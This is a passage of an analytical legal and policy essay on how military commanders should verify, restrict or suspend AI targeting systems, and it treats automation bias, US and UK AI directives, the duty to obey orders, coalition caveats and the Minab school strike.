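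Sometimes people notice a reason for doubt and proceed anyway. In the CNN story carried by KEYT, two sources said that senior commanders ignored the age warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Training analysts to be more sceptical would not have prevented that. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing instructions require personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior leaders rather than the operator's psychology. They suggest that early reports of Israeli operators having only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders accepted. If so, raising the required confidence level would have changed more than making reviewers more attentive.

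### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Most research on automation bias comes from outside the military, but Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In most of the test rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

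People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow its advice. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures are better evidence of who defers to AI than of who defers too much, because the advice could be right and a switch is not necessarily a mistake.

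In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of these trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% for the public (143 of 1,592). In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI. Both groups rejected correct advice, which the study calls "algorithm aversion", at almost the same rate (44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public).

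The aversion figures probably exaggerate how often people distrusted good advice. Four of the nine conditions offered AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 counted. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues treat only a changed answer as following advice, so a cadet who was already right and kept that answer would count as averse. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

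The automation-bias result is stronger, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice while the public scored 52%, close to chance. They were also volunteers and took the test three years after the public did. The adjustment for practice scores accounts for part of these differences. The test measured only errors of commission, so it gives little evidence about whether an officer would miss an age warning. Half of the possible advice was also wrong, whereas an officer who works with a mostly accurate system may become less alert.

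Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had extensive testing and in 4.6% when it did not, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). At least some future officers respond to information about reliability, so it makes sense for a headquarters to display a system's latest test result beside each output.

Accidents have involved both reliance on faulty automated systems and rejection of correct output. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian,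 but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Simply telling officers to distrust the system would do little to prevent an accident like the one in 1988.

### A second look or new evidence

At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether approval provides control depends largely on what the person does before giving it.

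Asking whether an output looks right, which Wolf calls a human plausibility test, can catch absurdities such as a "fighter" who is six years old or a "weapons store" in the middle of a lake. Wolf doubts that a reviewer could retrace everything the software did in the time available, and thinks the test's value depends on training, working hours, available time and how understandable the system is. The test is weakest against errors that look plausible, because the reviewer sees the same misleading data that the software used.

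Checking an output against evidence the system has not used can expose an error that looks plausible. If an image model flags a building, a reviewer might ask the water company who pays the bill, or have someone watch who goes in. Wolf points out that such a check has its own error rate and will sometimes lead staff to reject a real target. But it adds far more than a quick review if its errors are independent of the software's, as the earlier calculations showed.

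Several national manuals describe verification broadly enough to include this kind of evidence. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, Denmark's manual extends verification to anything that can clarify the specific nature of the person or object. Norway's requires attackers to locate "the right person" in a planned attack, and the US manual requires confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target. Verification is therefore incomplete if other evidence confirms that a man is a fighter but nobody has checked that he is the man in the car.

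According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, Israel's later checks include corroboration and a review by legal advisers, who also verify the facts. These checks would address much of the concern if they bring in new evidence, but advisers who see only a file that the software assembled can judge only whether its output is plausible.

The order of work also matters, because an analyst who writes down what a photograph shows before opening the machine's label has an independent opinion to compare with it. Participants in both aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, which may have made them more willing to stand by their own judgement than an analyst who sees the label first.

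### Five responses

The following responses to a system whose reliability is in doubt are listed from mild to severe. AP I does not set out a sequence, and a commander can go straight to whichever response fits.

1. Seek independent corroboration. This suits a single doubtful output when there is time to look further, and it costs little more than some drone hours or a few phone calls. The analyst records the sign, the source consulted and what that source could have shown to contradict the output, and tells whoever nominated the target. Staff can rely on the output again if the new evidence supports it.
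2. Drop the output. A commander should do this if corroboration fails or cannot arrive in time, and then judge the rest of the file alone. Staff mark the flag as withdrawn and remove it from any summary or ranking that includes it, since a later reader may otherwise mistake the summary for separate evidence. They tell everyone who received the nomination. The flag returns only if staff resolve the doubt that led them to withdraw it.
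3. Restrict the system. This fits a fault with a known boundary, such as buildings with solar panels, and it preserves the rest of the system's usefulness. The written restriction should be simple enough for a tired analyst on the night shift to apply. All users and the test team need to know about it. To lift it, the team must show acceptable results on new cases from the excluded class.
4. Suspend the system. The case for suspension is strongest when nobody can say which outputs are affected, for example after signs of tampering. Staff record the version, the time and the last output that they have reason to trust, then go back through every pending nomination that relied on later ones. They tell higher headquarters, the developer and other units with the same version. If higher command has ordered the system's use, the commander must raise the problem there.
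5. Cancel or suspend the attack. The commander must stop if the target appears to be civilian, or if the remaining evidence no longer meets the legal threshold. Suspension keeps the option open while staff look again. They record who stopped the attack, when and why, and tell the strike crew, the troops who were counting on the strike and any other headquarters that might attack from the same list. The attack resumes only after fresh verification of that target. A repaired model is not enough.

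Stopping an attack and suspending a system are separate decisions. Postponing one strike on a warehouse may have almost no adverse consequences, while suspending a platform that the whole theatre depends on may have serious ones.

A restriction can also apply to only some of a model's outputs. If a model has started to flag too many weapons stores, staff may stop using it to nominate targets but continue to receive its warnings about possible schools, since a false warning only requires them to check again, while a false nomination can get people killed. However, staff must not treat the absence of a warning as clearance to attack.

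CSET recommends a "responsible AI officer" in each unit, who would document system flaws and user mistakes and report incidents to a higher authority, much as safety officers report accidents. Such an officer could notice that three battalions have each disregarded the same odd kind of output, which would not alarm any one battalion on its own. The ICRC wants users to retain the "operational capacity to disregard outputs". A headquarters that cannot work for a day without its software lacks that capacity, even if its written procedures allow it to disregard outputs. A headquarters can test whether it has the capacity by practising with the software switched off.

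### What must be shown before use resumes

A repaired system should be tested even if an engineer says the fault is gone. At a minimum, it should handle the cases that exposed the fault. It should also do well on new cases, because a repair may fix only the known examples. Someone other than the person who made the repair should check the results, and the official who approved the system should decide whether they are good enough.

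Short tests are easy to pass by luck. Suppose testers check 20 new flags from the image model and find five errors, or 25%. That looks like a return to its normal 27%. But a model that was wrong 45% of the time would produce five errors or fewer in about one test in 18. With 100 flags, the chance of such a model producing 27 errors or fewer is below one in a thousand. Checking a larger sample takes longer, which is a problem for a commander who badly needs the system.

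A commander can shorten the wait by running the system without letting anyone act on its outputs. Analysts work as they would without it, and testers later compare its flags with what the analysts established. If results are good for one district and still uncertain for another, the commander can restore use in the first and keep it suspended in the second for now. CSET also recommends regular certification of the units that use these systems, which is relevant because testers may find during a suspension that the software worked properly and that people had been using the wrong threshold.

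### A fixed site with days to spare

On Monday, staff in the River District review a strike planned for Friday. The target is a building that the image model has flagged as a weapons store, with a score of 86. The file has an age warning because nobody has observed the building for 14 months. On Sunday night, the supplier replaced version 4.2 of the model with version 4.3, and the number of flags has nearly doubled since.

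Delay would do little harm, as the building won't move and there are no reports that anyone is about to fire rockets from it. The commander puts the strike on hold and suspends version 4.3, which the approval does not cover. Engineers run the image through version 4.2 and get a score of 61, well below the approved threshold of 80, so staff drop the flag. The file now contains only a 14-month-old report of military trucks, which is far too little to justify an attack.

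Staff ask for 48 hours of drone footage and question an informant without revealing what they suspect. If soldiers unload rockets at the building on Wednesday, the strike may go ahead on that evidence, subject to proportionality and the other precautions, while version 4.3 remains suspended. If the footage shows mechanics repairing generators, the commander cancels the strike. In either case, staff review the other targets nominated since Sunday night, because the same update may have put other buildings on the list.

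### Troops under fire with minutes to decide

A platoon at the edge of a town is under mortar fire. An image tool marks a house as the firing point, but the tool is approved for use only in open country. A radar that traces mortar rounds back to their origin puts the mortar in a yard 150 metres from the house. The company commander has about four minutes to decide how to respond.

The commander has no time to find out why the tool and the radar disagree, and does not need to know. Nobody has tested the tool in towns, so its label cannot support an attack on the house. The commander disregards the label and considers the radar fix, what the platoon can see, and a drone overhead that can look at the yard in thirty seconds. If the drone operator sees a mortar crew, the commander can attack the crew, preferably with a weapon small enough to spare the nearby houses. If the operator sees nobody,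 the radar fix may still justify an attack, depending on how accurate the radar is and who is likely to be in the yard. If the commander had only the label, with no radar or drone, he or she would have to rely on smoke, cover or withdrawal.

If the tool had marked the yard as a clinic, that label, though untested, would still be a reason to spend the thirty seconds looking for signs of a clinic. The *Vincennes* crew also had only minutes, and time pressure made it easier for them to mistake an airliner for an attacker.

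In this case the enemy imposed the deadline. Human Rights Watch argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse a failure to take precautions. A headquarters that gives its analysts four minutes to check a stationary warehouse, because it wants a longer target list by evening, has imposed the deadline on itself. The ICRC notes that slowing down to allow "tactical patience" is a recognised way of reducing civilian casualties.

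Preparation can save time when a commander has only four minutes. If everyone in the company already knows that the tool's labels do not count as evidence in towns, nobody has to work that out under fire. The paperwork can wait until the shelling stops. An operator then saves the tool's output and the radar track, and the commander notes the time and the reason for ignoring the label. This lets the test team learn about a failure it could not have seen from headquarters.

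### Must a commander use AI if people make more mistakes?

Each of these responses returns some work to people, who also make mistakes. If analysts misidentify more civilians without the software than with it, suspending it could lead to more deaths. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), Grimal and Pollard go further and argue that future commanders will have to use AI as part of their duty to take precautions, and will have to respect its decisions not to follow orders. They mean machines far more capable than a target-ranking tool, so capable that one might consider them conscious.

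The idea has some support in existing law, since the ICTY committee's account of the duty to verify includes using available technical means. If an available, accurate tool can warn of a school in ten seconds, a commander would struggle to justify leaving it switched off. The US military has moved in this direction since the Minab strike. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

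The case is strongest for AI that can only stop an attack. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) sets out the possible combinations of human and machine judgement for a weapon with such a safeguard. In one, the operator fails to recognise a protected object, but the machine recognises it and prevents the attack. Suppose an operator misses 10% of protected sites and a machine misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated and either can stop the attack, both miss only 2% of the sites. The military disadvantage is that more lawful targets are also spared. If the operator wrongly treats 5% of lawful targets as protected and the machine 10%, together they spare 14.5%.

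AI that proposes targets is harder to defend on this ground. Suppose that, out of 100 nominations, analysts using the software wrongly include 8 civilians and analysts working alone include 12. Until something goes wrong, the software is the better precaution. But an unexplained change after an update makes the figure of 8 obsolete. The true number may now be 16, and a commander who keeps the system running because "people do worse" is relying on a test done before the update. Anyone who objects to suspending the system therefore needs a current comparison on the same kind of targets. A commander who has one may well be right to restrict the system instead of suspending it.

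A commander comparing an AI system with human judgment has to consider which kinds of mistake each makes as well as how many, because false positives and false negatives do different harm. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the American bail study, the judge's decisions were preferable to those of the risk-assessment tool alone if a false positive was considered about as bad as a false negative, or worse. Someone who gave false positives much less weight could not draw that conclusion. In targeting, the commander has to ask how many civilians each method puts on the target list and how many fighters it misses. The commander can also use the system only for warnings, wait for better evidence, or leave the target alone, since a duty to use the best available check does not include a duty to attack.

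Finally, people may do worse than the software because their own side has weakened them. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that US Central Command cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. An officer on duty has to work with whoever is left and may find that the software is the best check available. The leaders who made the cut are in a weaker position to argue that the software must stay on because the human alternative is poor, for much the same reason as a headquarters that sets its own impossible deadlines. To make that argument, they need to explain why they cut the team.

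## When higher command has ordered the use of a particular system

A commander who wants to restrict or suspend a system may be under orders to use it. A strategic directive is an instruction from political or senior military leaders to armed forces to adopt or use a given system or class of systems. Its drafters will probably never see the target file for a particular attack. The commander's freedom depends on the directive's exact wording, and the published directives require much less than their slogans suggest.

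### What the American directives require

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which sets the department the goal of becoming an "AI-first" warfighting force. He addressed it to the combatant commanders, among others, but it gives them only administrative tasks. Each had 30 days to appoint an "AI Integration Lead" and pick at least three AI projects to accelerate. One of the strategy's seven flagship projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to hitting it).

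The public text contains no instruction for a commander to accept an output, strike a nominated target or skip a check, and no guidance for a commander who discovers that a system is unreliable. It is unknown outside the government whether the classified annex contains either.

The pressure comes from other parts of the memo. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He is discussing how quickly to deploy AI, but a staff officer could take the sentence as advice about strikes too. The department will measure how much forces use AI systems and what effect this has, and will base funding decisions mainly on those figures. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Forces must also redesign their procedures as though today's AI had existed when they first wrote them, so a manual check will remain only if somebody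 includes it in the new version.

Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Under such contracts, suppliers cannot impose their own limits, such as a ban on targeting, but the rules on attacks still determine which uses are lawful. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the customary duty to verify a target.

The services have since issued their own versions. A US Department of Defense announcement presents a Navy strategy for an "AI-first" fleet, effective immediately, and U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* describes Air Force strategies aligned with Hegseth's. Several headquarters may rephrase such a policy before it reaches a squadron, and the rephrasing can turn "AI-first" into an instruction to follow the system's output.

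Feinberg's memo of 9 March, which ordered Maven's move to program-of-record status, mostly concerns officials. According to DefenseScoop, it contains almost two dozen directions on matters such as who administers the platform, who authorises it and which contract funds it. Feinberg calls AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of the plan to link US sensors, weapons and decision-makers, but none of the passages DefenseScoop quotes orders a commander to rely on Maven's outputs. US Transportation Command described Maven as one of several tools it uses. One provision lets the Pentagon's research directorate change the timetable if a step would harm delivery of Maven to the forces, but it does not address the risk that commanders receive the software before it is reliable.

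The Marine Corps message that widened access to Maven affects ordinary users most directly. Vincent reports that it also directs each command to name someone to lead the rollout. An account lets a Marine see an output but does not oblige the Marine to believe it. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that in November the Pentagon's AI office took its new name and the mission of building an "SI-First" military, but that existing programs continue unchanged.

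### What Britain plans

Britain has published even less that amounts to an order a commander could disobey. Its planned Digital Targeting Web is a set of systems that will link sensors, decision-makers and weapons. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as decision support for human operators, under a policy of "meaningful human control". In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a ground radar detects a suspected tank, the system alerts a commander to a nearby drone, and the drone confirms the tank before the system proposes a weapon. As described, the design includes independent corroboration of the radar detection.

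The Ministry of Defence promised the first elements of the Digital Targeting Web for 2026. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026), the minister Luke Pollard said that these would digitise selected targeting processes, but he declined to give a date for the whole system. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* criticises a "dearth of outcome metrics". Without such metrics, nobody will be able to tell whether the web has made British targeting more accurate or only faster.

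One of the project's principles, UK Defence Journal reports, is that assurance, legalities, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo". A generous reading is that staff should prepare checks in advance, so that a legal adviser already has the list of protected sites when a target appears. Under a literal reading, a check that took an hour would count as a failure even if it prevented a disastrous strike. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026, recommends balancing speed with robust safeguards, which fits the generous reading better.

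The American and British texts order forces to adopt and use AI, and they call for speed. A directive to a particular headquarters may go further and order staff to consult a system, to accept its output, or to work at a pace that leaves no time to do anything but accept it. Article 57 of AP I applies differently to each of these orders.

### An order to consult the system

If an order requires staff to run every proposed target through a platform and read the result, a commander can obey it and still disregard the result. The order determines which information the commander looks at, but not how much weight that information deserves, which will sometimes be none.

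An order to consult an AI system seldom specifies when to consult it, so the commander can comply and still have analysts record their own views before they open the output.

An order to consult an AI system can become, in practice, an order to accept its outputs if rejecting them takes much more paperwork than accepting them. For example, if a headquarters receives 40 flags a day, 27% of them wrong, and accepting a flag takes one click while rejecting it takes a 15-minute form, staff who reject every wrong flag will spend about two hours and forty minutes a day on forms. Some will start accepting wrong flags to avoid the forms. Usage figures that count only accepted outputs can have the same effect. It would be fairer to credit staff for checking an output even when they reject it, and to require a written reason for either decision.

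### An order to accept its output

An order might instead tell commanders to treat any building that scores above 80 as a verified military objective. Such an order would not change what is in the building or what anyone knows about it, so the duty to verify remains. A ministry cannot release commanders from that duty, because the duty binds the state itself. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not rely even on its own statutes to justify breaking a treaty, so it can hardly rely on an internal memo.

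The senior headquarters may know more than the commander does. For example, its test centre may have checked 2,000 recent flags from the commander's district and found that 98% were right, and that local officers who overruled the system were usually wrong. A commander who learns this has good reason to trust the output over a hunch. But that reason depends on the quality of the test, and repeating the result in an order doesn't make it more reliable.

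Standing orders also tend to stay in force after the test results behind them are out of date. If forces meet the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, a rule based on a January test could apply in March to a model that nobody has tested in the district where it is used. Even when the test is current, an officer who learns that a flagged building has become a clinic must stop the attack, because the duty to cancel applies however high the system's score is.

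Senior headquarters can also verify targets themselves. If headquarters orders a squadron to bomb a building after its analysts have watched it for two days, the pilots may normally rely on that work. But the squadron may be unable to tell such an order from one based only on an AI system's score. A squadron commander who suspects the order rests only on a score can call headquarters and ask whether a person has looked at the building.

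### An order that leaves no time to check

RUSI quotes a European general who would like to identify 3,000 targets a day. If a proper check takes half an hour, 3,000 checks take 1,500 hours, or 150 analysts working ten-hour shifts. A headquarters with 30 analysts has 300 hours, or six minutes per target. Ordering that rate would therefore cut the time for each check by 80%, even if the general never mentioned verification.

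More software won't necessarily help, because the shortage may be in the sensors needed to check its output. The RUSI paper explains that intercepted signals are often too imprecise to justify a strike, and that an enemy can broadcast false ones. Unless the signal comes from a remote and empty place, staff will need another sensor to look at the location, and many teams will want that sensor at once. The paper predicts that these checks will limit how far armed forces can speed up targeting. A system that flags twice as many possible targets also doubles the demand for drones to check them.

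A high tempo does not prove that anyone skipped a check. By some reports, US and Israeli forces carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the war with Iran, and RUSI attributes the scale to decades of accumulated data. Analysts who have studied a missile base for ten years may need only a fresh image on the day. When enemy launchers are about to fire, an hour's delay can also lead to deaths. These arguments for checking quickly are much weaker for a warehouse that was added to the target list that morning and will still be there days later.

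The officer who runs the 30 analysts may really have only six minutes for each file. That can excuse the lack of a longer check, but if a file still contains too little evidence after six minutes, the officer may not attack the target. The lawful way to carry out the order is to verify the 600 targets that the team has time for and pass on the other 2,400 as leads. If the general insists on 3,000 strikes, the order becomes one to accept the system's outputs.

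Higher command is responsible for the lack of time. The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) of AP I covers the conduct of military operations as a whole, including decisions about how fast a force will strike. Article 80 requires states to give orders that ensure respect for AP I and to supervise how their forces carry them out. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent breaches by the people under their command.

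Under these provisions, if the analyst did all that was feasible in six minutes, the analyst committed no breach, so the general had none to prevent and the mistake appears to be nobody's fault. The best answer is to apply the test of feasibility to each decision-maker separately. The analyst had only six minutes, but the general could have taken precautions by finding another 120 analysts, cutting the daily total to 600 or telling staff to strike only what they had verified. If setting the total counts as planning attacks, the duty to verify also applies directly to the general. Article 91 makes the state responsible for the acts of everyone in its armed forces, so the state cannot avoid responsibility by shifting blame between the analyst and the general.

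For a state that is not party to Additional Protocol I, the argument can rest on the customary duty to verify targets. The ICTY committee expected commanders to set up an effective system for evaluating target information, and a general who allows six minutes for verification that takes thirty has not done so.

### Whose resources count?

A government may reply that feasibility legally depends on the resources a force actually has. This is largely right, and it nearly always holds for the officer on duty. AP I doesn't require a poor state to buy satellites before it may defend itself. Every army could have employed more analysts by buying fewer tanks, and if courts could reopen every past budget, no commander would know in advance what the law required.

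The argument doesn't work for the people who decided on those resources. If it did, a force could reduce its legal duties by dismissing half its analysts, because only half as much checking would then be feasible. A rule meant to protect civilians can't sensibly give forces a reason to cut their own checks.

It helps to ask what the people who removed the resource knew, what they gained and whether they could have reversed the decision. An army that never owned a drone has not removed a resource. A general who moves analysts to a collapsing front has a strong military reason and can bring them back the next week. Leaders who disband a verification team as the fighting starts, because it slows down strikes, have made a choice about the conduct of operations. The lack of a team then results from their own failure and is a poor excuse for that failure. The cut to US Central Command's civilian-harm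 team would need the same scrutiny.

Cuts made in peacetime are harder to challenge legally. Article 57(1) applies to military operations, which do not include a budget decision made three years before a war. Article 80 does apply in peacetime, since it requires states to take all necessary measures to carry out their obligations, but a court is unlikely to use such general wording to decide how large an analysis team must be.

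Replacing older tools can also make an output harder to verify. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. This may well be an improvement, because an officer watching eight screens can miss something on one of them. The effect on verification depends on whether the old systems held separate evidence. If they all displayed the same database, no evidence was lost. If one of them held field reports that never entered Maven, removing it took away the source most likely to contradict a wrong flag, and a commander who later has no way to corroborate an output did not create that problem.

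Funding tools based on usage figures could make such losses more common. A tool that checks for schools may stop one strike in 500 and look idle the rest of the time, so whoever decides whether to keep funding it needs to know about the strike it stopped.

### The law on obeying orders

Soldiers must obey lawful orders, and armies punish those who don't. International law makes a narrow exception. Under Rule 154 of the ICRC's study of customary law, every combatant must disobey a "manifestly unlawful" order, meaning one whose illegality is obvious.

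The best-known description of that standard comes from an Israeli military court. In October 1956, Israeli border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers from Kafr Qasim who were returning from work and did not know that the authorities had brought forward a curfew. Some of the police pleaded that they had followed orders. The court held that a warning flies like a black flag over a manifestly unlawful order, whose unlawfulness is so plain that nobody needs a lawyer to recognise it.

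A separate rule determines whether an order protects the person who carried it out. The Nuremberg tribunal's charter excluded superior orders as a defence and allowed them only to reduce a sentence. Article 33 of the 1998 Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, is slightly less strict. An order can excuse a war crime, but only if the person was legally obliged to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. Similarly, under the ICRC's Rule 155, an order is no excuse for those who knew that the act was unlawful, or should have known because it obviously was.

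A warning about a system bears on the knowledge condition. A commander who has read that half of a system's flags are wrong, and who attacks a flagged house with no other evidence because a colonel ordered it, will struggle to plead ignorance. This does not settle whether the attack is a crime.

American military law starts by presuming that an order is lawful. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it at his or her own peril. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual likewise allows subordinates to presume that orders are lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. It also says that nobody should read an order as implicitly authorising a violation of the law of war if another reading is reasonably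 available. A commander can nearly always read an order to "use Maven for all nominations" as allowing him or her to use the system and verify its output.

### Why the order alone seldom justifies refusal

That rule protects commanders who disregard outputs, but it also makes it hard for them to refuse to use the system at all. Before any attack is planned, staff can carry out an order to use a doubtful system in many lawful ways, such as using its flags to decide where to send drones or checking those flags against their own findings. An officer court-martialled for refusing in advance would have to identify an unlawful act that the order required, and would be unable to do so.

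In exceptional cases, the order to use a system is itself manifestly unlawful when issued. An order to strike every house the system flags, whatever the analysts find, is one example, because it directs forces to attack people they know to be civilians. Few generals would issue such an explicit order.

One officer has successfully refused to work on an entire system. In 2003 Florian Pfaff, a German major, stopped working on a military software project because he feared that it would support the invasion of Iraq. A military court demoted him, but Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted him in 2005. The judges relied on freedom of conscience, which the German constitution protects strongly. The case therefore offers little help to an officer in most other armies, or to one who objects on statistical grounds.

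The commander has a stronger case for refusing once the order concerns a particular attack. If the order is to bomb a named building tonight and the file contains only a flag from a failed model, Article 57 forbids the attack, and in most armies the duty to obey covers only lawful orders. But the order may still not be manifestly unlawful, since the building could really be a weapons store. A commander who refuses risks punishment if a court later disagrees about the law or the evidence, while one who obeys may have a defence. These incentives favour obedience in the cases where doubt about a system is most likely to arise.

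Leaders could correct much of this with one sentence in the directive: "Nothing here requires anyone to rely on an output they have reason to distrust." They may fear that officers who dislike computers would use the sentence to opt out. Requiring officers to record why they rejected an output, and reviewing those who reject far more outputs than their colleagues, would deal with most such cases.

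### What a commander can do

The easiest step is to ask the superior what the order means. The superior will usually say so if the order only requires staff to consult the system, and may hesitate to put a stronger requirement in writing.

The commander should also talk to a lawyer. Article 82 of AP I requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to commanders "at the appropriate level". That need not mean an adviser in every company, and advisers have no veto. Their advice is much more useful if the commander asks about the specific attack: "May I attack this building based on this file, if the model is wrong four times in ten?" Asking only whether the system is approved may get a quick yes that doesn't settle whether the commander may attack the building. The adviser needs the test results as well as the system's output to answer the question about the attack.

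If doubt remains, the commander can object in writing and ask for a waiver in the same message. In the invented River District, a higher headquarters might order the use of version 4.3 of the image model, which the local approval does not cover. The commander could reply:

1. On 14 April you ordered us to nominate at least 30 buildings a day from version 4.3.
2. We have since checked 50 randomly chosen flags with drones, and 22 were wrong. At version 4.2's normal error rate we would expect 13 or 14, and chance alone would produce 22 or more less than once in a hundred such checks.
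3. A full check takes about five hours of work. My six analysts, on ten-hour shifts, can complete 12 a day.
4. We will keep consulting the model and will nominate every building we verify. We will not nominate a building on a flag alone.
5. I request permission to return to version 4.2 until someone tests its replacement, and either nine more analysts or a daily total of 12.
6. Please confirm by 20 April whether your order requires anything that I have declined to do.

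The message expresses no general dislike of AI and gives the superior several ways to agree. It also changes the superior's legal position, because a superior who has read it knows that the total leaves no time to check and can't later claim that a wrong strike was a surprise.

A commander who wants permission to slow deployment should ask someone with the power to grant it. In the United States, the commander will probably do better asking whoever issued the order than the Barrier Removal Board, which Hegseth created to speed up deployment.

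Refusing the particular attack is the last resort, and the commander should refuse no more than necessary. "I will not strike building 114 until a drone has looked at it" is easier to defend than "I will not use this system", because the superior knows exactly what would change the commander's answer and the refusal doesn't affect other targets. The commander should give the reason at once, so that other units with the same order can hear it in time.

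### When an ally has not approved the system

In a coalition, an officer may receive outputs from a system that their own government has never approved. A British officer in an American-led headquarters, for example, might see outputs from Maven every day. JSP 936 requires UK forces to satisfy themselves that foreign software meets British policy, and an American general cannot waive that requirement.

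NATO members that lend forces to a joint commander keep ultimate authority over them and can attach restrictions, known as caveats. Many coalitions also have a "red card holder" from each country, an officer who can withhold that country's forces from a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Australian pilots under American direction reportedly broke off dozens of attacks because they were not satisfied about the targets. A partner who distrusts a system therefore has a recognised way to decline, but an officer in the lead country's own chain of command does not.

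To use it, the partner has to know where a target came from. A ministerial answer published by UK Parliament (2026) calls interoperability with NATO allies a "core design requirement" of the Digital Targeting Web, which will exchange targeting information across allied forces. The faster allies pass on coordinates, the more easily information about how an output was produced can be lost. A British crew might receive a location and the word "verified" without learning that a foreign model proposed the target and a foreign analyst spent a minute checking it. Each shared nomination should state which system and version produced it and what independent evidence supports it. If this information is missing, the crew can treat the nomination as a lead.

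If British officers refuse to carry out a strike because they think the target is a school, but then refuel the American aircraft that goes to bomb it, Britain may still share responsibility. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act is responsible for that help. Ordinary doubt about a model falls well short of such knowledge, but a partner with specific evidence about a building should give it to the ally as well as withdraw.

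A system often lacks national approval only because nobody in that country has tested it, so the lack of approval is not evidence that the system is bad. A British officer may have to disregard an excellent American system that Britain has not approved when deciding what to attack, but should still recheck the next target if the system marks it as a clinic.

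## Judging a strike afterwards, with the Minab school as the case

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The available evidence points to a US strike that relied on an old record. Press reports say that commanders bypassed warnings about old data and that staff trusted targeting software too much. No court has ruled on the case and the Pentagon has not published its own findings, so any verdict must be conditional for now.

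### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis by Joseph Orenstein in Just Security, satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers disappeared and three public entrances opened. The images also show a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls decorated in blue and pink. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a colourful website and had been online for years.

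The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies US forces with target data, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command used this outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to a New York Times report relayed by Middle East Eye. The analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019 recorded them in a separate, unlinked tool, so the label stayed. The DIA oversees two databases, MIDB and MARS, and The Decoder mentions a delayed transition between them. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson pointed to the thoroughness of the agency's analysts.

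Commanders may also have had a reason to look again. Cohen's July CNN story, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, links the strike directly to the age warnings that, according to his sources, senior commanders bypassed for "expediency". The story does not specify whether a warning appeared on the school's own record or covered a large batch of records, and the legal consequences depend heavily on which it was.

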